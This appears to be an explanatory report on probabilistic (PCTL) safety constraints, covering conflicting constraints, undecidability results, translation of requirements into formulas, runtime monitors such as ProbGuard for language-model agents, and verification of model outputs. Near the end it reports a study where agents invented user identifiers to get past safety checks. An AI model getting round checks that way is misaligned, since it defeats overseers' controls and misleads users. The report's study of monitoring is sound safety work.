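| P≤0.01 [F≤100 collision] | P≤0.01 [F≤200 collision] | P≤0.01 [F≤50 collision] |

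Shortening the time limit tightens a constraint on a wanted event but loosens one on an unwanted event. If a user changes both the time limit and the probability bound, the new constraint may be neither tighter nor looser than the old one. For example, a car that always arrives after exactly 15 steps satisfies P≥0.99 [F≤20 arrived] but violates P≥0.95 [F≤10 arrived]. A car that arrives within ten steps on 96% of trips and never arrives on the rest satisfies the second constraint but violates the first.

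Nested formulas can be misleading. Take the constraint

P≤0.01 [F P≥0.5 [F≤5 collision]]

This constraint limits the probability of ever reaching a state from which the probability of a collision within five steps is at least 0.5. Raising 0.5 to 0.9 loosens the constraint, though it may look stricter, because fewer states then count as dangerous. A slider marked "stricter" would have to lower this threshold.

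### A worked conflict

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a fast route or a slow one. The default constraint is P≤0.01 [F collision], and a user requires P≥0.95 [F onTime].

| Choice | Arrives on time | Collides |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Always slow | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Fast on 31% of trips | about 0.71 | 0.01 |

The fast route satisfies the user's constraint and the slow one satisfies the default, but neither satisfies both. The policy can also choose at random. If it takes the fast route with probability x, the collision limit requires

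0.001 + 0.029x ≤ 0.01

so x can be at most about 0.31. The probability of arriving on time is 0.60 + 0.37x, which is then at most about 0.71. No policy can meet the user's demand without violating the default, because arriving on time on 95% of trips would raise the collision probability to about 2.8%. The system should reject the demand and tell the user that 71% is the most it can offer.

Even the 71% figure depends on the estimated collision probability for the fast route. If the data show only that this probability is between 0.02 and 0.04, a cautious operator would use 0.04, and the highest guaranteed figure would fall to about 69%.

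The mixture keeps to the collision limit only on average, since every trip on the fast route still has a 3% risk. If the operator wants the limit to apply to each trip once the vehicle has chosen its route, the default should be

P≥1 [X P≤0.01 [F collision]]

Only the slow route satisfies this, provided that the two choices lead to different states, and the best on-time probability drops to 60%.

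A user can also increase the danger without violating any default. Suppose the vehicle has always taken the slow route, and a user now asks for 70% of deliveries to arrive on time. The policy can achieve this by taking the fast route on 27% of trips, which raises the collision probability from 0.1% to 0.88%. The model still satisfies both constraints. An operator should therefore choose a default limit that would be acceptable if the system operated right at it, because users' demands may raise the risk to that limit.

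The user could also treat punctuality as a preference. The system would then maximise the on-time probability within the collision limit and reach 71% without reporting a failure. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool that gives users this choice. Users write constraints in ordinary language for a plan that a language model produces, and mark each one as hard or soft. A manager drawing up a rota might set a hard constraint that nobody works two shifts at once, and a soft one that workers get two consecutive days off. A model checker tests the hard constraints, and another language model judges the soft ones.

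According to Lee and colleagues, earlier research found that hard constraints alone were too rigid and that numerical weights for strictness confused users. Their own participants found the tool more useful with both types of constraint, and no harder to use. PCTL bounds are probabilities rather than weights, but many users would probably have similar trouble choosing between 0.95 and 0.99. The studies concern users' constraints on their own plans, so they offer little guidance on defaults that protect other people.

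### Can a program detect conflicts in advance?

Before any model exists, an operator may want to know whether a list of constraints is consistent, meaning that at least one Markov chain satisfies them all. This is the satisfiability problem. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that no algorithm can solve it for every PCTL formula, even when the only temporal operators allowed are F and G. The question had been open for more than 30 years.

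The proof translates a program into a formula. The program has two counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such programs can carry out any computation. In the formula's models, pairs of probabilities represent the counters' values, and the formula forces these probabilities to change from state to state as the counters would. The formula has a model exactly when the program can run forever while returning to certain instructions infinitely often. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can decide satisfiability for every formula.

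Model checkers normally work with finite chains, and *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2024) showed that the problem is undecidable for these too. That preprint also claims the general result, but the 2025 paper describes the earlier construction as settling only the finite case. The 2024 proof also shows how much can depend on the bounds alone, since changing just two probabilities in one of its formulas can make that formula require an arbitrarily large number of states.

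The finite and general problems differ because some formulas have only infinite models. An example is

P≥0.5 [G (working ∧ P>0 [F broken])]

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.5, a machine works forever even though it could always still break. It is true of a machine whose risk of breaking is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, since the probability that it never breaks is 0.5. In a finite chain, the risk can't keep shrinking, so a machine that could always still break would eventually do so with probability 1.

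It is also undecidable whether one PCTL constraint implies another, because this fails exactly when some model satisfies the first constraint but not the second. An interface can still compare numbers in simple cases, as in the table of tighter and looser constraints.

These results rarely prevent an operator from checking a practical set of constraints. Algorithms exist for several restricted types, including constraints that depend only on a fixed number of steps and those that only specify whether a probability is 0, 1 or in between. An algorithm can also decide whether any model with a given number of states satisfies the constraints.

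Besides, the operator most needs to know whether the constraints can all be met in the model at hand, not whether they are consistent in general. The delivery constraints are consistent, since a vehicle that always arrives safely and on time would satisfy both, but they conflict in this model. Ordinary checks are enough to show whether a finished policy satisfies the constraints. Deciding whether any policy in a given MDP satisfies them all is harder, and for arbitrary PCTL formulas it is undecidable, as Chodil and Kučera note. But if the constraints are several simple limits on the probability of reaching certain states, such as those on collisions and late deliveries, a linear programme can decide this.

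### Changing a constraint after a failure

If no permitted repair produces an acceptable model, SRI International lets the user change the constraints and train again. This can be an honest correction when a constraint can't be met. For example, a hospital might require a survival probability of 0.9 in the sepsis model, where the best policy reaches only 0.8751. That limit doesn't make 0.87 acceptable, and the hospital may decide not to use any policy from the model.

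The same option lets a developer loosen a constraint until the model passes. The lane-change chain fails the bound of 0.99 with a two-step deadline, but it would pass if the developer allowed three steps or lowered the bound to 0.98. The engineers may have overestimated the length of a step, so that three steps are still quick enough, or the developer may have just looked for numbers that the model could meet. The final formula and verdict are the same in both cases. A developer could even set every bound just below the computed probability, and then no model would fail.

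The most important safeguard is to prevent the people who train a model from relaxing its defaults. Whoever approves a change should ask for a reason that doesn't depend on the failed check, such as new measurements of braking distance or a change in regulations. They should also apply the new default to every comparable model, which makes the consequences easier to see. Across a fleet that makes a million trips a year, raising a collision limit from 0.001 to 0.002 per trip permits 1,000 more collisions a year, though the change may look minor for one vehicle.

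The developer should record each version of a constraint, the model's result against it, the reason for any change and who approved the change. The final report should include the computed probability and the number of attempts as well as the verdict. A reader could then see that a model passed at a threshold of 0.98 after failing at 0.99.

These rules have to cover more than the probability bound. If a developer redefines "collision" to exclude contact below 5 kilometres per hour, the constraint becomes looser although the formula stays the same. Removing a starting state, shortening the period in which a collision counts or lowering the trust threshold can also loosen it. If the system adjusts the threshold automatically, the operator should set a minimum.

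Users need fewer restrictions on changing constraints they added themselves. If a customer lowers their own punctuality requirement from 95% to 70%, the defaults still protect everyone else.

### From a user's words to a formula

Few users can write PCTL, so the patent suggests an interface that translates ordinary language with ARSENAL, a tool that SRI International had already developed. Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014), in *ARSENAL*, describe how it works:

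1. The tool joins phrases such as "Lower Desired Temperature" into single terms.
2. A parser finds the grammatical relations between the words.
3. A set of rules turns these relations into logical ones. For example, "upon" becomes an implication.
4. The tool writes the result as a formula.

The patent suggests ARSENAL for entering PCTL constraints, but the 2014 version produces LTL and other formulas without probabilities. Someone would still have to supply the probability bound and decide which part of the formula it applies to.

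Ghosh and colleagues tested the tool on 188 sentences that they hadn't used to develop it, and it achieved an F-measure of 0.63. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the parts of each formula match those of the correct one, not the share of formulas that were right. A formula can match in most parts and still have the opposite meaning. In one case, the rule that a radio unit "shall never initiate a communication session" lost its negation because the tool treated "never" as a reference to time. The tool was also sensitive to word order. When the researchers changed "if A then B" to "B if A" in 40 sentences, which keeps the meaning, the tool translated only 65% correctly.

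ARSENAL also checks whether its formulas are consistent with each other. This is possible because satisfiability is decidable for LTL, but no such check can work for all of PCTL. Even for LTL, the check may miss a dropped "never", since the wrong formula can still be consistent with the others.

Structured English avoids many of these errors by restricting what the user can write. In FRET, NASA's requirements tool, the runway requirement might read "whenever incursion the Detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy detected". Each part of the sentence fills a fixed field, and the tool looks up the formula for that combination of fields. The developers can therefore test the translations in advance. Mavridou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 random Markov chains, used a separate program to compute the expected result for each, and compared it with PRISM's result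 for the formula.

FRET has defaults that a user may not notice. If the user leaves out the timing, FRET uses "eventually", and if the user leaves out the probability, it uses 1. A user who omits both therefore requires something to happen with certainty but sets no deadline. Users also have to learn that "upon", unlike "whenever", means "when this becomes true". Although their partner at RTX had expertise in formal logic, Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months discussing 21 requirements with the partner to confirm that the formulas had the intended meaning.

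Language models accept unrestricted sentences, but they often produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. That figure may not apply to temporal logic, and they rate the evidence for most of their survey's main claims as very uncertain.

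Combining the two approaches seems to help. In one project, Mavridou and colleagues found that translating requirements into FRET's structured English first gave significantly more accurate formulas than translating them directly into logic. They also cite a study in which such intermediate steps increased correctness by 18–43%. *LTLGuard* (2026) instead combines small language models with symbolic reasoning.

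If a translator gets each constraint's formula right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, a list of ten constraints has only about a 35% chance of being entirely correct. An error in a default affects every model, so specialists should write and test the defaults. For common user-set constraints, an interface can offer tested templates in which the user chooses only the event, the deadline and the probability.

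Users who write constraints in their own words need a way to check the resulting formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models translate 15 requirements and explain each formula in plain language. An explanation can reveal a mistake, but if the model misreads a requirement, its explanation may describe that misreading instead of what the formula means.

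Example runs are a more reliable check, because a program can calculate whether each run satisfies a given formula. When the researchers tested a network protocol against the requirement that a device eventually leaves a certain state, ARSENAL's model checker found a run in which repeated messages kept resetting the device's timer, so the device never left. The run revealed an assumption missing from the original documentation.

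The same method can help a user choose between two translations. Suppose a user writes "warn me before the battery runs out". Two plausible formulas are P≥0.99 [¬empty U warned] and P≤0.01 [¬warned U empty], which differ in the same way as the two versions of the authentication rule:

| Example run | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| The warning comes five steps before the battery is empty | Success | Success |
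| The battery never runs out and no warning comes | Failure | Success |
| The warning comes in the same step as the battery runs out | Success | Failure |

Most users would want the verdicts in the last column, and they can say so without reading either formula.

Runs like these test the path formula but not the probability bound, because no single run can violate a limit of 1%. The interface can show frequencies to help users choose the bound. For example, a user who asks for a battery that "almost never" dies without warning could choose between once in 100 days and once in 1,000 days.

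## Can agents built on large language models be held to PCTL constraints?

Researchers have so far used PCTL mainly to monitor language-model agents while they run. A program computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls too low. Requiring an agent to satisfy a constraint before release is harder, and the closest work covers the text a model generates but not an agent's use of tools.

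A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model receives a goal, chooses an action such as a web search or a robot movement, reads the result, and then chooses the next action.

### Why these agents are harder to check

To build the induced chain of a neural-network policy, a developer needs an MDP that lists every state each action can lead to. Nobody has such a list for a home, an email account or the web. The developer can instead learn a Markov chain from recorded runs, but the recordings mix the agent's choices with its surroundings' responses. If either changes, the developer needs new recordings.

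A language model also bases each action on everything in its context, including old instructions and the results of earlier actions. Two agents in the same kitchen may act differently because one agent's user has promised to watch the stove. The developer could treat each complete history as a separate state, but then hardly any state would occur twice. With 20 possible actions per step, there are about 10 trillion ten-step histories.

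Finally, these agents change often, because a provider may replace the language model several times a year and developers revise prompts and tools in between. Any of these changes can alter the transition probabilities, so a chain learned before the change may no longer describe the agent.

### How ProbGuard works

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues designed ProbGuard to predict violations before they happen. The version accepted for the software-engineering conference ASE 2026 works in these steps:

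1. An expert defines the unsafe states and a few predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each moment.
2. ProbGuard turns each moment of the recorded runs into a vector of truth values, one per predicate.
3. It counts the moves between vectors to learn a Markov chain, usually with smoothing for possible moves missing from the recordings.
4. While the agent works, ProbGuard finds its current vector and uses PRISM to compute P=?[G ¬unsafe] from there.
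5. If the result is below a threshold θ, which the user sets, ProbGuard intervenes.

The agent may therefore continue only while its current state satisfies P≥θ [G ¬unsafe]. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

In the researchers' main example, a household agent is cooking dinner when it gets a second job, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The state is unsafe when the stove is on, the agent is elsewhere and the limit has passed.

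When the agent plans to leave with the stove on, the chain gives a probability of 0.86 that it will stay safe. This figure could arise if, at each step, an absent agent returns with probability 0.43, exceeds the limit with probability 0.07 and otherwise stays away, and if an agent that returns always finishes safely. The probability of staying safe would then be 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.07) = 0.86. Because this is below θ = 0.9, ProbGuard adds an alert to the agent's prompt containing the rule, the current state and the transition behind the prediction. The language model still chooses the next action, and may leave the stove on.

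These three predicates can't show the risk rising during an absence. An agent that has been away for one minute has the same vector as one away for nine, so the computed probability stays the same until the limit passes. The expert could add a predicate such as "five minutes have passed", but each new predicate can double the number of states.

The query also has no time limit. That suits a household task, which ends. But as with the blood bank, an assistant that runs indefinitely will almost certainly fail at some point, so the monitor would always intervene. Adding a limit, as in P=?[G≤100 ¬unsafe], avoids this.

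Some rules have deadlines, such as one requiring a car to start moving within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, after a light turns green if nothing is in the way. Since PCTL can't give such a rule a single probability, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the chain and compute the probability that it never runs out. As printed, their countdown allows one cycle too many. The extra cycle hardly matters when the limit is 100, but another of their rules requires a car to stop within two cycles, and the countdown allows three.

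### Driving: early warnings and false alarms

The researchers first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules. Apollo contains no language model, so the test shows how the monitor performs but not how well it predicts a language-model agent. They learned each chain from only 30 runs, fewer than their own accuracy bounds require. The table gives the average warning before a violation, in seconds:

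| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
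| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning is 15.84 seconds, but three of the seven warnings give less than a second's notice. A check takes about 0.1 seconds, which is longer than the warning in scenario 4. The researchers suggest checking only every 0.5 to 1 second to save computation, but then the other two short warnings could also come too late.

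The 38.66-second warning is of little use because, at θ = 0.7, the monitor also raises an alarm on every safe run. An alarm that sounded at the start of every trip would also detect every violation.

Setting θ to 0.3 avoids false alarms, but the monitor then stays silent until the chain puts the probability of a violation above 70%. In scenario 3, a left turn, the probability of a collision is 56.78% when a slow car has to give way to another vehicle. That is enough for an alarm at θ = 0.5 but not at 0.3. The chains may overstate the danger on ordinary trips, since the scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations. That could explain why safe runs cause so many alarms at the higher thresholds.

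Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. With ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 and REDriver at its strictest setting, ProbGuard warns earlier in two scenarios, REDriver in three, and they tie in two. We can't tell from this comparison which monitor is better without REDriver's false-alarm rates.

### Household tasks: safety and completion

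The second test did use a language model. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and carried out simulated tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for household agents. ProbGuard either halted the agent or re-prompted it with an alert. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows how many completed tasks each setting gave up for every unsafe run it prevented:

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
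|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

Re-prompting reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as it did without a monitor.

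Whoever sets the halting threshold has to decide how many completed tasks to give up to prevent one unsafe run. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 loses nearly four completed tasks for each additional unsafe run it prevents. That may be worthwhile to prevent a kitchen fire but not a broken plate. Re-prompting loses far fewer completed tasks, but it leaves 14% of runs unsafe, which some owners may not accept.

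Agents probably complete so few tasks under the strict setting because it halts many of them before they do anything. At θ = 0.9, an agent can't start a task if the chain predicts more than a 10% chance of it going wrong, and without a monitor 40.63% of runs went wrong.

If the chain is accurate, a monitor that halts the agent at a threshold of θ = 0.9 keeps the probability of an unsafe run to at most 10%. Re-prompting the agent instead gives no such guarantee, and the observed rate of unsafe runs was above 10%. The chain describes an agent that never received an alert, so it doesn't account for how an alert changes what the agent does next. To predict how a re-prompted agent behaves, the developer would need recordings of runs with alerts.

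Halting the agent can also be dangerous. If ProbGuard stops the household agent on the porch, the stove stays on. A benchmark could still count the run as safe, because it ends before the ten minutes are up. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues mention turning off the stove remotely, which is a better intervention for this rule.

An agent may also look for a way around a restriction. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a program blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers to get past the checks. Dantas and colleagues suggest that probabilistic warnings avoid this problem by leaving the agent free to find another plan. The household results don't settle whether this is so, because at least 38% of re-prompted runs ended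 with neither a violation nor a completed task.

ProbGuard needs little computing time for small models. Computing the probability from scratch takes about 430 milliseconds per decision, but the chain doesn't change during use, so ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance and look it up. This takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states, the most that five predicates can produce. Ten predicates can produce 1,024 states, and 30 recorded runs would leave many of them with little or no data.

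### Learning the model during use

AgentGuard, which Roham Koohestani introduced in 2025, learns a model of the agent's behaviour while the agent works. According to Dantas and colleagues, the model is an MDP, and AgentGuard uses a probabilistic model checker to compute quantitative properties from it at run time. They report no test results for AgentGuard, so its warnings and false alarms can't be compared with ProbGuard's from their account.

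Learning during use could help after an update, because new observations would gradually correct the old probabilities. It is less reliable at the start, when there are few observations. If an agent has taken an action five times without harm, the true probability of harm could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need recordings from before release or a cautious rule for rare actions.

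An MDP can also separate the agent's choices from their outcomes. If the risk is high but one available action would make it low, the monitor can recommend that action. If every action leaves the risk high, the monitor should call a person.

### What acceptance before release would need

A monitor such as ProbGuard checks a condition in the agent's current state but does not establish how often the agent will reach a bad state. An acceptance condition has to limit how often this happens over whole tasks, for the agent and its monitor together. For example, a household agent might have to satisfy P≤0.01 [F unsafe] from the start of every task. At the observed rates, the agent would fail this requirement in all six settings in the table.

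The developer also needs a constraint on success, such as P≥0.5 [¬unsafe U done], which requires the agent to finish at least half its tasks without a violation on the way. With halting at θ = 0.9, the agent avoids violations on 97.4% of runs but could satisfy the success constraint only if the bound were lowered to about 0.1.

The result would apply only to the tested version of the language model, with the same prompt, tools and monitor, and the developer would have to repeat the test when any of these changed. To show after every monthly update that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs are unsafe, a developer would need about 36,000 runs a year without a violation, on tasks that represent what users ask for.

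The household test was much smaller. The percentages for halting all match whole numbers of runs out of 192 after rounding, so each setting probably had about 192 runs. The 2.60% at the strictest setting would then be 5 unsafe runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 6%, so the test could not show whether the agent meets even a 5% limit.

### Checking generated text

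A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a developer can check its text before release without estimating probabilities from recordings. If each state of the Markov chain is the whole text so far, the chain also includes the full history. However, the number of possible texts makes checking difficult.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presented LLMChecker, a tool that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. The user sets the share of the probability to cover, the maximum number of tokens per step and the text length. All other continuations go to a single end state. A separate program scores each text, for example by counting male and female terms, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score. The researchers applied LLMChecker to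 models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

For Gemma, the three most likely tokens cover 90% of the probability on average. If the tool keeps exactly 90% at each step, after ten steps it covers only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the probability of all continuations. If it then computes a probability of zero for biased text, the true probability could still be as high as 65%. Keeping more tokens would improve coverage, but three per step already give about 59,000 texts after ten steps and 3.5 billion after twenty.

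*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) includes the omitted probability in the result. The chain gives a lower bound on the probability of a correct output. Adding the probability of every path that the tool cut short gives an upper bound. Suppose the lower bound is 0.93 and the cut paths have a total probability of 0.05. The true probability is then between 0.93 and 0.98, so the model passes at a threshold of 0.9, fails at 0.99 and is undecided at 0.95. To settle the result at 0.95, the tool can expand the cut paths that matter most and check again.

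The first case is a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. It has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible part descriptions. Each plan must begin with one operation that gives the part its shape, followed by any refining operations and then any finishing ones. A program labels each finished plan that follows this order "ordered", so the query is P=?[F ordered].

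Spieker and colleagues tested eight versions of the model, trained on different shares of the data. One version trained on 15% of the data scored 100% on the test set. However, if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would have a more than 9% chance of producing a plan that it would never produce by always choosing the most likely token. Some of these plans might be acceptable alternatives, but in versions trained on very little data, the most likely one put the operations in the wrong order.

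The researchers also calculate the share of inputs that satisfy a constraint, which can serve as a practical acceptance condition. For example, a manufacturer could require at least 95% of parts to satisfy P≥0.99 [F ordered]. Because the calculation uses the lower bounds, it can understate this share for the tested parts but never overstate it. For an unwanted output, the manufacturer should use the upper bound instead, because a lower bound of zero doesn't prove that the model can't produce that output.

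The method needs more states when the model is uncertain. The version trained on 1% of the data needed an average of 934 states per part, compared with 16 for the version trained on 10%. Spieker and colleagues also applied the method to a model that writes chemical formulas with a vocabulary about 50 times larger, using a separate program to test whether each molecule was valid. General language models have vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens and usually write much longer texts.

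Agents are harder to check because the language model's probabilities don't cover the results that tools return. These methods could check a single decision, such as whether the agent deletes a file after a given instruction, but checking a whole task would also require the probability of every result a tool might return.

### How much work exists

ProbGuard is the only one of the 38 studies surveyed by Dantas and colleagues that addresses probabilistic safety. The survey states that none of the studies applies PRISM-style PCTL checking to agents' plans. ProbGuard does send PCTL queries to PRISM, but it checks an agent's behaviour during use rather than a complete plan in advance.

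The survey also wrongly lists ProbGuard's running time as unreported, and in one place it gives the completion rate as 80.4%. The agent actually completed 47.74% of tasks, which is 80.4% of the number it completed without the monitor. The survey's search missed relevant work too, and when the researchers repeated it in September 2026, they found 11 more papers that met their criteria, including AgentGuard. The survey is therefore better evidence that such work is rare than that a particular kind of check doesn't exist.

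Some newer work bounds the probability of a violation without using PCTL. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write security policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules, for agents that use terminals and other tools. Their upper bound accounts for components that sometimes fail, such as a detector of personal information, and holds even if the failures are correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of leaks. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 leak in 10,000, but if they always miss the same leaks, both miss 1 in 100. A PCTL check can allow for this by letting the probability of joint failure range from 0 to 1% and using the worst value.
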